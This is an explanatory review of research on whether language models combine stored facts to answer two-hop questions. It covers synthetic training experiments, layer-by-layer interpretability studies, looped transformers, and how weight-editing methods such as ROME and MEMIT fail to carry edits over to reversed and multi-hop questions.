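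A model pretrained without any combined sentences and fine-tuned on single-fact questions answered 97 percent of those questions correctly for held-out people, but only 1 percent of two-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8 percent for exposed people and left it at 1 percent for held-out people. The researchers then tried nine formats of extra pretraining data. Eight contain combined sentences, and the ninth only restates single facts as structured data. The table shows five of the nine.

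| Extra text about the exposed group | Exposed people: single facts | Exposed people: two-hop | Held-out people: single facts | Held-out people: two-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single facts as structured data | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Combined sentences that name the friend | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Combined sentences that don't name the friend | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Combined facts as structured data, friend not named | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
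| Named and unnamed, as sentences and structured data | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

No format raised two-hop accuracy for the held-out group above 2 percent. In some conditions, the models also lost many single facts about these people, perhaps because the combined text left less room for ordinary biographies. This loss can't explain the whole failure, because a model that recalled each fact 40 percent of the time and always combined the facts it recalled would get about 16 percent of two-hop questions right. A Llama-style model provides a cleaner comparison. With unnamed friends in structured data, it recalled 99 percent of the single facts about held-out people but correctly answered only 1 percent of two-hop questions about them, compared with 77 percent for exposed people.

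The success with exposed people is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning did not include the test questions, but pretraining included combined sentences about the test people. If one of those sentences gave the birthday of Zinedine's friend, the model could recall the answer without identifying the friend as Thierry. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1 or 2 percent, and Karmim and colleagues conclude that the combined text probably teaches associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. So 76 percent is best treated as an upper limit on how often the model composed facts.

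Combined sentences that name Thierry didn't help on their own, even though they mention both Zinedine and the birthday, possibly because a model can predict the birthday from Thierry's name and ignore Zinedine. But Llama did learn from documents that named Hay, so training on related facts together may help in some arrangements and not in others.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Llama answered questions about Nadia, who had never appeared in a combined context. Karmim and colleagues' conclusion that latent composition requires exposure to combined contexts in pretraining is therefore too strong as a claim about the person in the question. It may still hold for the bridge entity, since Llama's bridge entity, Scala, was not new. The study of 100,000 people can't separate the two cases because the held-out people's friends were also held out, so the missing exposure could have mattered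 for Zinedine or for his friend Thierry.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated these possibilities. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial symbols, with 20 facts about each entity. The model saw every single fact, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions. The researchers then tested it on new combinations:

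| Fact needed first | Fact needed second | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used in other two-hop questions | Used in other two-hop questions | Perfect after long training |
| Seen only on its own | Used in other two-hop questions | Improves later in training |
| Used in other two-hop questions | Seen only on its own | Near chance |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | Near chance |

The outcome depends on the second fact the model needs, which matches both of the other studies. Each of the 243 held-out triplets stood alone, so training never used Hay's birthplace as the second step of any question, and the same is true of the held-out people's attributes. But the creator of Scala has probably served as a second step in pretraining, in text that refers to the language without naming it. The result also fits Johnston and colleagues' account, in which a transformer needs a later copy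 of a fact to use it as a second step.

In the experiment with symbols, Zhang and colleagues divided facts, not entities, into the two groups. An entity could therefore be the bridge in many training questions, and the model would still fail on a different fact about the same entity. That model needed separate training on each fact as a second step. This suggests that it is slightly wrong to say, as is common, that models succeed with entities from pretraining because those entities have appeared in many combined contexts.

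Such a model would still need far less practice than one that stores every answer separately. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with 20 relations each, every basic fact is the second step of 20 two-hop questions on average. If practicing one of those questions were enough for the model to answer the other 19, it would need 20,000 practice questions to answer all 400,000. The experiment doesn't show how much practice each fact needs.

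For large models, the explanation remains plausible but hard to test. Almost any well-known fact has probably been a second step in some document, so the explanation can account for nearly every success in hindsight. It may also account for the difference between countries and years, if people write about "the country where she was born" more often than about events in "the year she was born". The training data is undisclosed, however, so nobody can count such cases. Gemini 3 Pro's success with numbers as bridge entities shows that the low score for years was not a fixed limit.

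A better test would put the invented fact second. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Scala's mascot is a heron called Blenk, and the tester asks for the mascot of the language that Martin Odersky created. The model should fail if it needs practice using the mascot fact as a second step, but succeed if it only needs a well-established representation of Scala. Balesni and colleagues tested only cases with the invented fact first.

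### What follows from a pass or a fail

If shortcuts are excluded, a right answer shows that the model used both stored facts for that question, unless the answer was luck. A score clearly above chance, such as Llama's 20 percent, therefore rules out the view that a model stores only separate answers. Such a score doesn't show that the model has one reusable entry per fact, because a model with two copies of each fact could also pass. It also doesn't show that the model can combine other facts, so a tester should report scores by type of bridge entity. An average would hide the difference between 80 percent for countries and 6 percent for years.

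The models that failed on wholly invented triplets could recall both facts, could combine them with chain of thought, and had been trained on the same kind of question about other triplets. Their failure is good evidence that these models, as trained, can't combine those facts internally. But the same Llama model could combine an invented fact with a real one, so the failure is weak evidence that language models in general store facts without shared parts.

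## Where in the network the second step fails

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to identify John Lennon (the bridge entity), carry that result to the last word of the prompt, and then look up his spouse. A model that knows both facts could fail at any of these points. In experiments on small models trained from scratch, the failure occurs at the second lookup. The model finds the bridge entity, but later layers can't use it to retrieve the second fact. The evidence from large pretrained models is less clear.

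### One question, layer by layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced the three steps in six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly when part of the prompt was removed. For example, they shortened "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

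The researchers read the activations with Patchscopes, a form of patching. They take a vector from the question and insert it into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model continues with a description of John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him. This method can detect an entity in early layers, before the logit lens shows it.

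The table gives the average layer at which each step first became detectable in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. The researchers detected the second step partly by blocking attention from the last word to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time and checking whether the output changed.

| Step | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge entity readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
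| Information passes to the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Right answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The steps come in the expected order when the model answers correctly, but when it answers wrongly, information tends to leave the "Imagine" position before the model has identified Lennon there. Part of this difference may come from how detections were counted. For wrong answers, any change in the output counted, whereas for right answers the model had to stop giving the correct answer.

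The other models show less of a delay. On wrongly answered questions, the bridge entity appeared later in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and slightly earlier in the other two. The method found the bridge entity in only 41 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. In the rest, the method may have missed it or the model may have reached its answer another way.

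### Feeding a later vector to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues suspected that the model often identifies Lennon only after the layers that could supply his spouse have run. To test this, they ran a question and saved the vector at one word in a later layer. They then ran the same question again and put the saved vector at the same word in an earlier layer. This method, called back-patching, lets the early layers process the later layer's output.

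They applied it to questions that a model had answered wrongly even though it could recall each fact separately. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer in 32 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model and the word they patched. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was 39 percent when they patched at "Imagine" and 47 percent when they patched at the last word.

These figures count a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so each question gets many attempts. A good control would make the same number of random changes and count how often at least one produced the right answer. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which.

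The successful pairs also suggest that back-patching helps in more than one way. At "Imagine", it worked best with vectors from the lower layers, probably because it helped the model finish identifying the performer. At the last word, it worked best when researchers moved a vector from an upper layer to a lower one. This fits the idea that the second fact is available only in lower layers, but back-patching also gives the model more layers of computation, which might help for other reasons. The failed attempt to train the Russ and Hay facts into the right order of layers also gives reason to doubt that lateness explains everything.

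Pan and colleagues describe another failure, which Yu and colleagues found in 2025. In some wrongly answered questions, the upper layers gave the bridge entity so much weight that it outscored the answer, so the error didn't come from the bridge entity appearing too late. Yu and colleagues raised accuracy substantially by adding a form of attention that lets lower layers use what higher layers have computed at other words.

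### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model works through the steps in order, the bridge entity should become readable in earlier layers than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that this order often doesn't hold for questions with more steps. They applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-step questions in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using only those where the model answered both the whole question and each step correctly.

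On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at the last word at layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity didn't become readable at the subject (the equivalent of "Imagine") until layer 5.6. A model can't derive an answer from an intermediate result it hasn't computed yet, so at least some of these answers must have another source.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, based on all the words read so far, and that attention in later layers extracts the answer. Under this account, the words of a question can trigger recall of its answer before the model has found the intermediate entities. A model fails when it recalls too little about the later steps, or when attention doesn't raise the answer above other candidates.

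Researchers tested whether the early signal at the end of the question affects the answer by replacing the activations there with ones from a run in which noise was added to the subject. In GPT-J, this lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing activations at the subject did, especially for longer questions. In Llama 3, the better of the two models, replacing activations at the end of the question had much less effect than replacing them at the subject.

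The result is weaker evidence against Biran and colleagues than it first appears, because Liu and colleagues found no inversion in two-hop questions, where Llama 3's bridge entity became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. An early answer to a longer question could also come from a shortcut, which Liu and colleagues say may happen when the early signal decides the answer directly. So a large model probably uses several routes, and the order in which entities become readable can't show which route produced a given answer.

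### What very long training changes

Researchers can remove most shortcuts by inventing every fact and training a small model from scratch. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) did this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* with an eight-layer transformer and 2,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to other entities, and the model trained on all 40,000 facts.

The researchers also trained the model on two-hop questions, but only ones built from 95 percent of the facts (the "practised" facts). The other 5 percent, 2,000 "isolated" facts, never appeared in the two-hop training questions.

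After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned over 99 percent of its training data but answered at most 9 percent of new two-hop questions about practised facts. Researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, and its accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100 percent. Such a jump long after a model has memorised its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on questions that combined two isolated facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

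Wang and colleagues could read the bridge entity from layer 5 even before the jump. But when they replaced the layer 5 activation with one from a different question, the answer rarely changed, so the model was mostly recalling memorised answers without using the bridge entity. During the jump, the replacement changed the answer much more often. Layers 0 to 5 now performed the first lookup and layers 5 to 8 performed the second.

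The researchers suggest that the model changes method because the second method needs fewer stored entries. In a typical run, the training data had 273,600 two-hop questions. Memorising all of them along with the single facts takes 313,600 entries, while storing each single fact once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers takes at most 80,000. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks unneeded weights, and stronger weight decay made the jump come sooner. Increasing the number of two-hop questions per single fact also made it come sooner, but enlarging the dataset at the same ratio did not.

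This also explains the failure on isolated facts. The model stores a second copy of a fact in the upper layers only if that fact serves as the second step of some training question. Isolated facts never do, so they have no copy there. The bridge entity was still readable at layer 5 in these questions, so the failure comes after the first lookup.

A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example by age, and it learned to compare entities whose ages had never appeared in any comparison. The model looks up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and uses its upper layers only to compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough. The model can therefore use an isolated fact as long as it doesn't need that fact late in the network. Greenblatt's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar contrast between adding two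 recalled numbers and using the sum for another lookup.

### The first step works even for isolated facts

Zhang and colleagues used the same design, and their model could combine an isolated fact with a practised one only if the isolated fact came first. They then tested whether the model forms the same internal vector for an entity when different facts lead to it. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and Kim's boss. The researchers ran "Kim's boss" and saved the layer-5 vector at "boss", which should stand for Hay. They used it to replace the vector at "spouse" in the question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse. If the model still answers "Showing", Hay's birthplace, the two vectors are interchangeable.

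As a control, the researchers replaced the vector with random noise. Accuracy fell, so the answer depended on the vector. They also took the activation for the second relation from a question with a different answer, because the activation from the original question might already have contained "Showing".

Early in training the swap usually failed, so the model had a different vector for Hay in each context. Later the swap began to work with vectors from practised facts, at about the time the model learned to answer new questions that combined those facts. It worked with vectors from isolated facts later still, as the model began to use those facts as first steps. This timing is consistent with shared vectors causing the improvement, as one would expect if they did, but doesn't prove it.

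So this model has a shared representation of Hay, which is one requirement of compositional storage. Russ's marriage can be an isolated fact and still lead to a vector that later layers can use. This doesn't explain why those layers can't get from Hay to Showing if Hay's birthplace is an isolated fact.

### A fact the model knows but can't use

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation with the single question about Hay's birthplace. The model reads "Hay" and "birthplace", and its lower layers look up the answer. By layer 5, the vector at "birthplace" already represents Showing, so the upper layers only have to turn that vector into the output "Showing". Training on the single fact therefore doesn't train the upper layers to look up Showing from Hay.

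In the two-hop question, those same upper layers receive a vector for Hay together with the relation "birthplace" and have to do the lookup themselves. They can do this for a practised fact, because the combined questions in training required it. For an isolated fact, they have learned only to output an entity that the lower layers have already found.

To test this, the researchers fitted a single linear map from the model's vectors at layer 5 to its vectors at the last layer, then tested it on other examples. The map predicted the final vectors almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, so the upper layers were doing something more complicated for those questions. The map for single facts is unlikely to depend on a separate association for each fact, because it worked on facts it wasn't fitted to. Linearity alone would not rule out lookup in the upper layers,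 since a matrix can also store associations.

This gives a precise meaning to the idea that a model stores a fact in an unusable form. The weights connect Hay and "birthplace" to Showing, and the model answers the direct question correctly. But the connection is in the lower layers and responds to the word "Hay" as input. In the two-hop question, a vector for Hay first becomes available at layer 5, after those layers have run, and the later layers have no such connection. The model has both the fact and the bridge entity, but it can't combine them in a single forward pass.

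This model correctly answers thousands of questions it never saw in training, as long as the second fact is a practised one, so it does not store all its facts as separate answers. The limit applies only to isolated facts used as the second fact. This is close to Johnston and colleagues' two-copy arrangement, except that isolated facts have only the first copy.

If the diagnosis is right, giving the upper layers the missing connection should fix the failure. Zhang and colleagues continued training only the layers from 5 upwards on the isolated facts. These layers received a pair of internal vectors, one for the entity and one for the relation, instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on questions that used an isolated fact second improved substantially. The repair supports the diagnosis, but it works by teaching the upper layers each fact separately, so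 the model still doesn't have a single entry for each fact that it can use in either step.

### Running the same layers twice

If lower and upper layers share the same weights, any fact stored in the lower layers is also available in the upper ones. Wang and colleagues tried this with an eight-layer model whose last four layers had the same weights as the first four. The model learned to combine facts that had appeared only in isolation during training, although this took much longer than for facts that had appeared in combination.

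Zhang and colleagues tested the same arrangement, often called a looped transformer, with two model designs. They trained each design on artificial symbols and, separately, on natural-language facts from Wikidata. The table shows the looped models' accuracy on new two-hop questions.

| First fact | Second fact | GPT-style, symbols | Llama-style, symbols | GPT-style, language | Llama-style, language |
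| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated | Practised | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Practised | Isolated | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Isolated | Isolated | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

The ordinary eight-layer model stayed near chance in the last two rows. Looping removes most, but not all, of that failure, and it helps the Llama-style models less.

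A looped model can reuse a fact only if its vector for Hay in the second pass resembles its vector after reading the word "Hay". Zhang and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They compared a bridge entity's layer-5 vector when the model had inferred the entity to its layer-1 vector when the model had read it as a word. The similarity was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. So looping changes both the location of the fact and the vector for the bridge entity, and the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes.

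Looping might also help simply because it adds depth. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by running a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. The model failed on questions that combine isolated facts when the block ran once, but had some success when it ran twice. An ordinary model with eight different layers has the same depth and does the same amount of computation as the block run twice, yet its accuracy on these questions stayed at zero however long it trained.

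Kohli and colleagues also looked inside that ordinary model and found that it could produce the bridge entity in the questions it got wrong, which agrees with both earlier studies. The looped models went through an additional stage of learning. They first memorised the training data, then learned to combine practised facts, and only much later learned to combine isolated ones. With four repetitions, this last stage took about 10,000 passes through the data, compared with about 100 for memorisation. A looped model tested too early would therefore appear to have the same limit as an ordinary one.

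More repetitions at test time also let the models answer questions with more steps than any in training, but too many repetitions made the answers worse.

### Showing the fact in a different position

Changing the training data, like looping, can make isolated facts usable. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept an ordinary eight-layer transformer and changed only the training data. They presented each individual fact in its usual form and again with a placeholder token that moved it to the positions where the second step of a two-hop question takes place. The extra examples contained no new combinations of facts.

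On a small set of 200 entities, the model learned to answer questions that combined isolated facts, eventually as accurately as those it had practised. Without the extra examples, its accuracy on questions combining isolated facts stayed near zero.

The researchers then removed parts of the training data to see which ones mattered:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new form, the model failed to combine them.
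- When all the practised facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared in the new form, the model succeeded only partly. In a larger version of the experiment, this was not enough to produce any success.
- When the training data had no two-hop questions, the model failed on practised and isolated facts alike.

Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new form to the skill of combining facts, because they appear both in the new form and in two-hop questions. The isolated facts share the new form and so can benefit from that skill. This explanation fits the results, but the accuracy figures don't show where in the network the facts are stored. The model may have stored a second copy of them in its upper layers, as Wang and colleagues' account would predict.

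### The identity bridge for two-hop questions

Another change to the data is to add statements that carry no information, like those that helped a model learn to reverse facts. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained small models on first facts such as Russ's spouse, second facts such as Hay's birthplace, and examples where the input and the correct output are both "Hay". The training data included no two-hop questions.

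Without the identity examples, the model never found the answer when the researchers replaced the word "Hay" in the birthplace question with the model's internal result for "Russ's spouse". With the identity examples, several kinds of transformer answered nearly all two-hop questions in the simplest setting, where each subject had only one first relation.

This looks like composition, but Lin and colleagues conclude that the model learns a direct link from Russ to Showing. Their proof uses a one-layer model that adds up one row of scores for each word in the question. As with reversal, training favours the table of weights with the smallest nuclear norm. Consider a simplified version with only the four numbers that link each person to the right person or city:

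$$\begin{pmatrix} \text{Russ} \to \text{Hay} & \text{Russ} \to \text{Showing} \\ \text{Hay} \to \text{Hay} & \text{Hay} \to \text{Showing} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & g \\ h & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two facts in the training data fix the numbers on the diagonal at 1. For $g$ and $h$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is

$$\sqrt{4 + (g - h)^2}$$

which is smallest when $g$ equals $h$. Without identity examples, both can stay at zero, so Russ's row contains nothing about Showing. An identity example forces $h$ up to 1, and the cheapest table then raises $g$ as well. Russ's row now favours Showing, although no training example mentioned the two together.

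The model combined the two facts during training rather than when answering the question. If the fact about Hay later changed, rewriting only Hay's row in this one-layer model would leave Russ's row pointing to Showing.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a related result in another simplified model. Training on identity examples makes the learned vectors for Russ and Hay similar, so what the model has learned about Hay carries over to Russ. Without these examples, the two vectors stay nearly at right angles and the model can't answer two-hop questions. The proof that identity examples are necessary applies only to that setting. Wang and colleagues' models learned to combine practised facts without identity examples, because their training data included two-hop questions.

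The direct link is also fragile. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine. When they kept only a fraction of the identity examples, accuracy was close to that fraction, so the model hadn't learned in general to treat an inferred entity like one it had read. Venuto and Venuto tried identity examples in their setting, where each entity had 20 facts, and found no composition.

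These results complicate the use of two-hop questions as a test. Excluding every training text that mentions both Russ and Showing rules out one kind of shortcut, but the model can still form a direct link between them from separate facts. Lin and colleagues report signs of such links in larger language models they fine-tuned, where correct two-hop answers consistently came with an association between subject and answer. Researchers can't distinguish such a link from a lookup through Hay at question time by accuracy alone, but they can by replacing Hay's vector while the model answers.

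### Architecture, data or both

Architecture affects whether a model learns to use isolated facts as second steps. The looped models learned to do this, while ordinary models of equal depth, trained on the same kind of data, did not. But an ordinary transformer can also do it, since Venuto and Venuto's did after it had seen each fact in a second form.

The most plausible reading is that the architecture determines what the training data has to cover. In an ordinary transformer, learning a fact for direct questions doesn't make it available for use as the second step of a two-hop question, so training has to cover both uses. A looped transformer can do without the extra training because its second pass uses the same weights as the first.

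Looped models still need suitable data. Those trained by Zhang and colleagues and by Kohli and colleagues all saw 273,600 two-hop questions about practised facts, which gave them ample opportunity to learn how to combine facts in general. Abramov and colleagues, cited by Pan and colleagues, found that natural text often has too few combined facts per single fact to trigger the late jump, but that adding artificial combinations can make up for this.

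It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models, because the small models trained mostly on artificial symbols, with one token per entity and one fixed question format. A large model may have learned many well-known facts in both positions. That would fit Llama's partial success when the second fact was real, but nobody has located the two copies of a fact in a model of that size. Obscure facts and facts added by fine-tuning are the most likely to remain isolated.

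The looped models are the most informative case for the wider question of how facts are stored. When a looped model combines two isolated facts, it probably uses the same weights to recall Hay's birthplace directly and to recall it as the second step of a question about Russ's spouse. If so, editing that fact once should change both answers, whereas in an ordinary transformer with two copies, both would need editing.

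## Measuring whether an edited fact changes its consequences

To test an edit, researchers change one stored fact in a model's weights, check that the model gives the new answer, and then ask about facts that follow from the new one. Models usually pass the direct check but almost always fail when the question reverses the edited fact. Their scores on two-hop questions vary widely, depending on which of the two facts the researchers edited, which method they used and how they scored the answers.

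### How ROME rewrites a fact

The standard weight edit is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built to test their account of feed-forward layers as a memory. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. ROME changes a single matrix, the one that turns keys into values in the feed-forward part of one middle layer. Meng and colleagues choose a layer from the range that their tracing experiments had linked to recall. The edit then has three steps:

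1. Find the key. The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", record the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the name, and average the results. This gives $k_*$.
2. Find the new value. With the weights unchanged, gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model say "Paris" when asked where the Space Needle is. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains a tower.
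3. Change the matrix so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $W$ is the old matrix and $C$ summarises the keys that it usually receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that map $k_*$ to $v_*$, this one disturbs the outputs for the usual keys least, measured by total squared error.

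Multiplying the new matrix by some other key $k$ shows how far the edit reaches:

$$\hat W k = Wk + \alpha(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

For the Space Needle's own key, $\alpha$ is 1 and the output becomes $v_*$. For other keys, $\alpha$ depends on their overlap with $k_*$. If $C$ were the identity matrix and all keys had length 1, a key with an overlap of 0.1 would get a tenth of the change.

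The formula also shows why the edit works in only one direction. The question "Which tower is in Paris?" contains "Paris", which produces a different key, so $\alpha$ is probably small. Even a large $\alpha$ would help little, because the search in the second step chose $v_*$ to make the model more likely to produce "Paris", not "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that changing a fact in both directions takes two ROME edits.

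MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Park, Kim and Jo explain in *SUIT* (2025) that AlphaEdit adds a projection, which removes any directions from the update that the keys of preserved facts use.

### Six checks on one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of several thousand edits based on Wikidata, with six evaluation criteria. In the paper's running example, the edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

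| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Now Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Now Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Now Carminowe |
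| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

The two compositionality criteria correspond to the two groups of answers that should change when Bob gets a new boss. The edited fact is the first step of a two-hop question in Compositionality I and the second step in Compositionality II, where the model must first work out that Prince founded the record label. Logical generalization is a reversal in this example, but it covers other rules for other relations, such as the rule that a place inside a city is also inside that city's country.

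Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded and only questions about facts the model already knew. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9 percent when the edited fact was the first step of a two-hop question and 37.7 percent when it was the second. MEMIT scored 35.3 and 39.1 percent. Both methods did worse on logical generalization, where ROME scored 26.5 percent and MEMIT 29.0 percent. Average scores over all six criteria ranged from 38 to 66 percent across the models and weight-editing methods they tested.

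A wrong answer after an edit isn't necessarily the old answer. The researchers sorted 200 failures for each combination of method and model. After ROME edits, the model gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, it gave a non-answer such as "unknown" or named something irrelevant. If the model had stored each consequence separately and the edit had left those entries alone, the old answer should have been much more common. The sample probably exaggerates this, though, because it seems to cover all six criteria, and on questions about Prince's mother the old answer is correct and can't count as a failure.

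### Longer chains of facts

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edits on questions that need two to four facts. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, dropped any chain that contained a fact GPT-J couldn't recall, and changed one or more facts in each remaining chain. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The test question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The answer was Emeryville, the home of Pixar, before the edits and should be Beijing afterwards.

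The table gives their results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Questions answered directly | Questions answered with chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Zhong and colleagues describe this as a catastrophic failure, but 40.5 percent is too high a baseline. GPT-J could have answered some of the original questions by a shortcut, such as having read about WALL-E and Emeryville together, and after the edits that shortcut leads to the wrong answer. A better baseline would be the score on the original questions with shortcuts excluded, which is likely to be lower.

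The scoring, by contrast, inflates accuracy, because each case has three wordings of the same question and one right answer is enough. ROME's accuracy on a single wording could therefore be as low as 2.5 percent.

### A score of exactly zero

In 2025, Park and colleagues repeated the RippleEdits tests on 100 single edits to facts about popular entities. They compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with their own method, SUIT, which restricts the key and value to the components that matter most for the edited fact.

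| Criterion | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
| Edited fact first | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
| Edited fact second | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Alias | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| Preservation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.074 |
| Specificity | 0.597 | 0.500 | 0.220 |

AlphaEdit averages 0.55 over the six criteria but only 0.23 over the first three, which require an inference from the edit. Of the other three, a method can score well on preservation and specificity by leaving other facts alone, and a question about an alias is close to a rewording of the edit. An overall average is therefore a poor measure of propagation.

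The zeros are suspicious and may reflect a fault in the test, because three methods that score very differently elsewhere all got zero, and because the older study found 37.7 and 39.1 percent on GPT-2 XL for the same criterion. Park and colleagues don't report how many questions remained after filtering. At the benchmark's average rate, 100 edits of this kind come with about 390 questions that use the edited fact second. In the original study, the filters kept between 71 and 94 percent of all questions about popular entities, depending on the model. If they kept a similar share here, the zeros are based on hundreds of questions.

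MEMIT scored 13.1 percent on aliases, whereas no method in the original study scored below 86.8 percent. A successful edit should nearly always carry over to an alias, so the filter may have let failed edits through, or MEMIT may have damaged the model. The questions themselves can be answered, since GPT-3 got 65.6 percent of such questions about popular entities right in the original study when the new fact was in its prompt.

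The design of the edits could also explain this. All three methods attach the new fact to the key, a vector the model computes when it reads "Prince", but the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records never mentions him. The edit can work only if the model forms a similar vector before it reaches the edited layers. In Llama 3 8B, which Park and colleagues used for most of their analyses, the edited layers are 4 to 8. Biran and colleagues traced two-hop questions through the same model and found that the bridge entity became readable at layer 8.9 on average, even for questions the model answered correctly, so the edited layers have usually run by then.

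The older scores may also be too high. When the edited fact comes second, the right answer is always the name that the edit inserted, so if an edit makes "Nicholas Carminowe" more probable everywhere, the model will get some of these questions right by accident. SUIT and AlphaEdit are designed to prevent that spillover.

A real weakness in the methods seems the more likely explanation for AlphaEdit and SUIT, since their edits clearly succeeded. But the 0.000 score shouldn't be treated as precise until someone repeats the test and reports the number of questions. Even a true zero would not show that the model stores the founder's siblings as a separate fact, because the edit may have missed a later copy of the sibling fact.

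### Reversed questions after an edit

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE for reversal. One of its edits makes Paris the capital of England instead of France. The model should then answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. The researchers kept only cases in which the unedited model gave the original answer, here London, so every score starts from zero. A later version of the study added newer models. These are its results for Llama 3 8B:

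| Method | Edited direction | Reversed, open question | Reversed, yes or no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 96% | 0.3% | 9% |
| ROME | 99% | 0.2% | 35% |
| MEMIT | 98% | 0.2% | 29% |
| AlphaEdit | 98% | 0.9% | 30% |
| New fact in the prompt, with worked examples | 98% | 51.8% | 77% |

Results for Qwen-3 8B, a model from 2025, are nearly the same. ROME scored 0.3 percent on open reversed questions, and the prompt method scored 48.2 percent.

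The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret. The question "Is the capital of England Paris?" includes both items, so the model can start from Paris and use the edited fact in the direction it learned, as models seem to do with multiple-choice questions. An edit could also make a model more likely to answer yes to any such question. Asking about a third city, such as Rome, would test for that bias.

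The test is also harder than a reversal test on invented people. After the edit, the model holds two conflicting facts, that Paris is the capital of England and that England's capital is London, and it passes only if it favors the new one. This may be why even the prompt method succeeds only about half the time. When Xu and colleagues examined that method's answers to 1,000 reversed questions, most of the wrong ones were the original answer. Berglund and colleagues' models had no conflicting fact stored, and they reversed facts in their prompts almost perfectly.

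A conflict between facts can explain why London is still more probable than Paris after the edit, but not why the edit doesn't raise the probability of Paris. Xu and colleagues measured the probability of the new answer to the reversed question, and most weight edits left it unchanged or lowered it. This agrees with the ROME formula.

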